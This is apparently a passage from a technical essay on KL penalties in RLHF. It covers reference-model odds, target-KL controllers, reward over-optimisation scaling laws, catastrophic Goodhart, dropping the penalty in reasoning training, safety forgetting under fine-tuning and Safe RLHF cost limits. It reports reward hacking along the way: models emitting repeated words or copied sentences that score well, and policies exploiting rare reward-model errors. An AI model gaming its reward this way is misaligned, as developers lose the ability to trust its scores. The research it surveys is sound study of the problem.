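Suppose a user asks for help with something dangerous. The reference model complies 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, and the reward model gives 1 point for refusing and 0 for complying. With β = 0.5, the weights before rescaling are 0.1 × e² = 0.739 for refusing and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for complying. Dividing each by their sum, 1.639, gives an optimal policy that refuses 45% of the time and still complies 55% of the time, even though refusing earns the higher reward.

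Dividing one probability by the other removes Z and shows why:

π*(harmful) / π*(refusal) = [ π_ref(harmful) / π_ref(refusal) ] · e^((r_harmful − r_refusal)/β).

The learner keeps the reference model's odds between two answers unless their rewards differ. The table gives the probability of the harmful answer under the optimal policy.

| Reward for refusing minus reward for complying | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
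|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 55% | 0.04% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 86% | 55% |
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| −0.2 | 92% | 93% | 98.5% |

If the reward model gives the two answers equal scores, the harmful one keeps its 90% probability at any β. If it scores the harmful answer slightly higher, perhaps because that answer is more detailed, a weaker penalty makes the learner more likely to give it. Reducing the harmful answer's probability to 0.1% requires the other answer to score 9.1β higher, and no finite difference reduces it to zero.

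### An early target-KL controller

The method predates the current generation of chatbots. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to continue fiction in a positive or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise articles. Without a KL penalty, the model produced meaningless strings of repeated words that scored well. The penalty kept the text coherent, on topic, and close to the kind of text on which the reward model had been accurate.

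Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller find β:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 ),

β ← β(1 + 0.1e).

The clip limits the relative error to the range from −0.2 to 0.2. Suppose the target is 6 nats, the measured divergence is 9 nats and β is 0.1. The relative error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.102. At a divergence of 6.6 nats, it would rise by 1%. Since no update can raise β by more than 2%, doubling it takes at least 35 updates. The controller also lowers β when the divergence is below the target, which encourages a learner that has stayed close to the reference model to move further away as long as doing so increases its reward.

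The divergence targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for positive text. Raters preferred continuations from the model trained using 5,000 human comparisons to the original model's 86% of the time for descriptive text and 88% for positive text.

An accident during this work shows that a KL penalty does not protect against a wrong reward. A coding error made the model maximise the opposite of its reward, while the penalty still kept its output close to natural language. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to continue every opening, however innocent, with fluent, sexually explicit text. Ziegler and colleagues noticed the error only after training had finished.

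The trained summarization models mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and raters preferred these copies even to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that raters were checking for copying because it was quick. The reward model had correctly learned the raters' judgements, but those judgements were a poor guide to the quality of a summary.

### Reward over-optimisation

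Measuring how much harm reward errors do requires knowing the true reward, and collecting enough human judgements for that is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

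They used two methods of optimisation, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence from the reference model is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9 nats.

With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted best were

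R = d(a − bd) for best-of-n, and R = d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 6 nats, and it went on to predict the results at 10 nats. Setting the derivatives to zero shows how much room there is for error. Under the first formula, the whole gain is gone once the divergence is four times its value at the peak. Under the second, that takes 7.4 times the peak value.

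Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a developer who knows a safe number of nats for one method can infer little about the other. Larger proxy reward models, and more data to train them, raised the peak gold score. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller model's.

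Changing the KL penalty coefficient β did not change the gold score at a given divergence. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, which had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds more widely, the amount of divergence matters much more than the method used to limit it.

Later work found similar curves in methods that don't use a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), use the equation r = β ln(π*/π_ref) + β ln Z to express the reward in terms of the policy. The difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt doesn't involve Z, so the language model can learn directly from comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement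 learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score.

Locating the peak requires the true reward, which a developer doesn't have. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a rule based on something the developer does know, the number M of comparisons behind the reward model. In a simplified model where the rewards of possible answers are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, they prove that

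gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where K is the divergence budget and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. Past a certain budget, the data no longer contain enough information to support any further gain. The useful budget grows only with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested best-of-n, with divergences of up to 8 nats, and a reweighting of reference answers that imitates the optimal policy. The highest gold score over all values of n grew roughly with √(ln M), as predicted, though for the smallest proxy a curve in ln M fitted about equally well. They leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work. The relationship between divergence and gold score was very different for reinforcement learning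 in the 2022 experiments, so the rule is a guide to how the divergence limit should scale with data but can't yet be used to choose the limit itself.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The curves above come from particular reward models, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* what a KL penalty can guarantee in general. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. Their result depends on how quickly large values become rare under the reference model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows.

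Their first theorem is that, if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. Such a policy nearly always copies the reference model, but very occasionally gives an answer whose proxy reward has an enormous error.

Suppose that, with probability 10/t, the learner gives an answer with an error of at least t. This adds about 10 points or more to its average proxy reward, whatever t is. The last two columns give the divergence for two kinds of tail.

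| Error t | Learner's probability | KL if the reference's probability is 1/t² (nats) | KL if it is e^(−t) (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the learner can make the penalty negligible by choosing rarer and larger errors, whereas with the exponential tail the same gain requires about 10 nats of divergence however the learner achieves it. In the heavy-tailed case, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the true value is no higher than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

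A second result gives conditions under which the penalty works. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper bound, then the true value under the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. A bounded reward also rules out the catastrophe, because no error can then be large enough to make up for its rarity.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were heavy-tailed, and most of the evidence suggested light tails. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored too highly. A policy that used the best of these sequences 1% of the time would diverge from the reference model by about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.03.

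The assumption that errors are independent of true value is the less plausible one. If it held and the errors were either bounded or normally distributed, the gold score in the 2022 experiments should have kept rising with the proxy score, as Gao and colleagues point out. The gold score fell, so at least one of those conditions did not hold. Kwa and colleagues also think that independence fails in practice.

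Their theorem for heavy tails shows that bad policies with high proxy reward exist near the reference model, but not that training would find them. They expect that reward and divergence would more likely grow together under an ordinary penalty. They are more worried about training that caps divergence or holds it to a target. Once divergence reaches that level, a learner can still raise its proxy reward by making its rare errors more extreme, and can make room for this by letting the quality of its ordinary answers slip. They support this with a toy model, not a proof.

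### Removing or resetting the reference model

Since 2025, much reinforcement learning for language models has used rewards from automatic checks, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. A reward of 0 or 1 is bounded, and a checker is usually harder to exploit than a learned reward model. This weakens one of the main reasons for a KL penalty, and many developers have dropped the penalty.

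The best-known example of training without a reference model is *DAPO* (2025), which modifies an earlier algorithm called GRPO. Both draw a group of answers to each question and make the answers that beat the group's average more likely. GRPO also penalizes divergence from the reference model. DAPO drops this penalty and keeps only a clip on the ratio between each token's new and previous probability. The clip acts as a trust region around the previous model, so it doesn't by itself keep the model near its starting point.

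*UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long chains of reasoning, drops the KL term. Two papers from 2026, *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* and *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, also build on the version without this term, the latter for understanding short video dramas. The usual argument for dropping it is that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point anyway. Mistral's 2025 report on its Magistral reasoning models adds that keeping a copy of the reference model wasn't worth the compute. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) says that removing the term encourages exploration, but warns that the model may drift into incoherent or irrelevant text.

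Other developers keep the penalty but update the reference model during training. ProRL, a method that NVIDIA researchers published in 2025 for unusually long training runs, periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the learner, because the penalty would otherwise come to dominate the objective and learning would stall. For R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained purely by reinforcement learning, DeepSeek similarly replaced the reference model every 400 steps and used a β of just 0.001.

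Such a small β barely affects the optimum. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), which for β = 0.001 is e^1000. The penalty can then do little except discourage changes that bring no reward. Those changes may still make up a large part of the total divergence. If the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time, the learner can solve it every time with a divergence of only ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, by keeping the correct answers in their original proportions and dropping the rest. Trained models usually diverge much further than that.

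Resetting weakens any protection the original reference model gave, just as moving the baseline does in control tasks.

A third group of methods varies the strength of the penalty from case to case. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair of answers its own β, and report better results on chatbot benchmarks than with a single fixed value. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights the penalty at each token by how certain the pretrained model is there, so the learner can explore where the pretrained model is unsure. This weighting worked better than the ordinary penalty when small models learned to add numbers longer than those in their earlier training. According to the paper, it does not correct for overconfidence, so a pretrained model that is confidently wrong could still keep the learner close to its mistakes,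 as overconfident baselines do in control tasks.

The best penalty strength also seems to depend on the subject. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek kept the penalty but noted that training on mathematics could work better with a weak one or none.

### Divergence and forgetting

A reference model has many abilities that the new reward doesn't measure, and training can damage them. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal found that when they trained models on a new task, the loss of older abilities tracked the KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task alone. For the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training on example answers.

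Reinforcement learning may keep a model close to the original even without a KL penalty. It reinforces answers that the model already gives, so among the many ways of solving a task it tends to find one close to the original model. Supervised training pulls the model towards whatever the examples contain, however far away that is. Reinforcement learning's tendency to stay close may partly explain why developers can drop the penalty without obvious damage.

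Fine-tuning can also undo safety training. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained several models to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on grade-school mathematics under a range of settings. The further a model moved from its safety-trained version, the lower its safety score, although larger models lost less. At a divergence of about 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness also collapsed. That comes to 60 nats over a 200-token answer, far more than the budgets in most of the examples above.

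Their remedy, FRPO, prepares the model in advance. It maximises the lowest average reward that any policy within a set KL divergence of the learner could have, minus the usual penalty for leaving the reference model. For a suitable λ, this is equivalent to maximising

−λ ln E[ e^(−r/λ) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

The first term penalizes occasional bad answers more than an average does. A model that scores 1 on 95% of its answers and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.95, but with λ = 0.2 its first term is only 0.57. A model that always scores 0.9 gets 0.9, so it ranks higher under FRPO. Unlike the first model, it has no bad answers that a small later change could easily make more common.

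In one experiment, Sabbaghi and colleagues varied β, the strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference model during safety training. A smaller β let the learner move further from the reference model and led to a higher safety reward after later fine-tuning. They suggest that a tight limit on divergence leaves too little room to find a policy whose reward stays high when the policy changes slightly. The choice of reference models probably also mattered. Neither the early Mistral model nor Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had strong safeguards, so staying close to them preserved some of their tendency to comply with harmful requests.

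The result was tested only with FRPO, not ordinary safety training, using 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless training prompts. It also held only among divergence budgets small enough to preserve helpfulness and the variety of the model's answers. It doesn't conflict with the link between divergence and forgetting, which concerns a later stage. Moving away from a weakly protected reference model can help during safety training, but the damage occurs when later training moves the model away from its safety-trained version.

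The evidence for FRPO as a whole is stronger. After fine-tuning on mathematics, its models refused more harmful requests than models trained with GRPO and did about as well at mathematics. In a separate test, models trained on mathematics then learned coding. Their accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 73% to 42% with GRPO, but only to 64.5% with the best setting of FRPO, averaged over three fine-tuning runs.

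### Adding a cost limit

When a single reward model scores both helpfulness and harm, a dangerous answer may score highest because it is very helpful. In Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University introduced in 2023, raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Developers train a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. They then train the language model to maximise expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost, using a learned multiplier λ. This is a CMDP with a reference model added.

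With both a cost limit and a KL penalty, the optimal policy becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) e^((r − λc)/β).

If the reward model scores the harmful answer 0.2 points above a refusal, the earlier reference model, which complies with a dangerous request 90% of the time, would comply 98.5% of the time after training on the reward alone with β = 0.1. If a harmful answer has a cost of 1 and the expected cost is limited to 0.01, a multiplier of 0.88 on the cost brings compliance down to 1%. The resulting policy is 2.2 nats from the reference model. If the developer had also set a hard limit of 2 nats on this divergence, no policy could have met both limits.

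Dai and colleagues applied their method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, in three rounds. On their test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from about half to under 3%. Each round also added new data, including prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so the drop was not due to the cost limit alone.

The limit applies to the average over prompts, so harmless answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others. The cost model gives harmless answers negative scores, so nine answers at −1 and one at +8 still average below zero. Rectified policy optimisation, which Xiyue Peng and colleagues proposed in 2024, prevents this offsetting by penalising the excess on each prompt separately. Another 2024 method, by Xinmeng Huang and colleagues, avoids adjusting λ during training. Because the formula gives the optimal policy for every λ, they can estimate the right value beforehand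 from answers that the reference model has already generated.

None of these methods enlarges a divergence budget when measured cost rises, as SPACE does. The controller from 2019 responds to divergence, the per-pair and per-token methods respond to the training examples or the pretrained model's certainty, and resets mostly follow the progress of training. Safe RLHF does react to cost, but in the opposite direction to SPACE. Its algorithm subtracts half of the KL penalty from the reward, adds the other half to the cost, and divides the combined objective by 1 + λ. What it maximises is therefore

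(r − λc) / (1 + λ) − (β/2) KL.

As λ rises from 0 to 9, the weight on reward falls to a tenth while the weight on divergence stays the same, so it takes ten times as much reward to offset each nat of divergence. Cost above the limit thus strengthens the reference model's pull relative to reward, much as it does in SaGui, even though the reference model may be the source of the harmful answers. This pull can keep the trained model from meeting the cost limit only if β is large or the difference in cost is small. With β = 0.1 and a difference of 1, a large λ can still cut the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of e^20, or nearly 500 million.

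A developer could build something closer to SPACE by raising the target of a KL controller whenever λ keeps growing and the cost stays over its limit, a sign that no policy near the reference model is safe enough. But the higher target allows any change that raises the training objective, including changes that exploit the reward model's errors. A KL divergence large enough to reach a safe policy from an unsafe reference model may already be past the point where the true reward starts to fall.
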